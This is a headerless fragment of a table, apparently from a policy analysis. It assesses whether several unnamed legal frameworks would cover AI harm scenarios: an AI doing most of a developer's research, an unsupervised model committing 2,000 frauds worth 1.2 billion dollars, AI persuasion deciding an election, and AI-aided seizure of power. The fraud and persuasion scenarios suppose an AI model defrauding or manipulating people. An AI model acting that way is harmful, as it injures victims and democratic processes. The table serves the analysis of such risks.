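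| AI does nearly all of a developer's research, as instructed | No, unless a listed harm is foreseeable | Probably, as a source of loss-of-control risk | Possibly, since such a model would come close to all three characteristics | Yes, through the separate trigger |
| An unsupervised model commits 2,000 frauds worth 1.2 billion dollars in total | Probably not, because of the single-incident rule | Probably, since no single-incident rule applies | No, if fraud is all it does well | Yes, as a course of conduct |
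| AI persuasion decides an election | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No, if persuasion is all it does well | Probably not |
| A small group uses AI to seize power without bloodshed | No | Probably, as harm to democratic processes | Only if the model has all three characteristics | Probably, through the catch-all |
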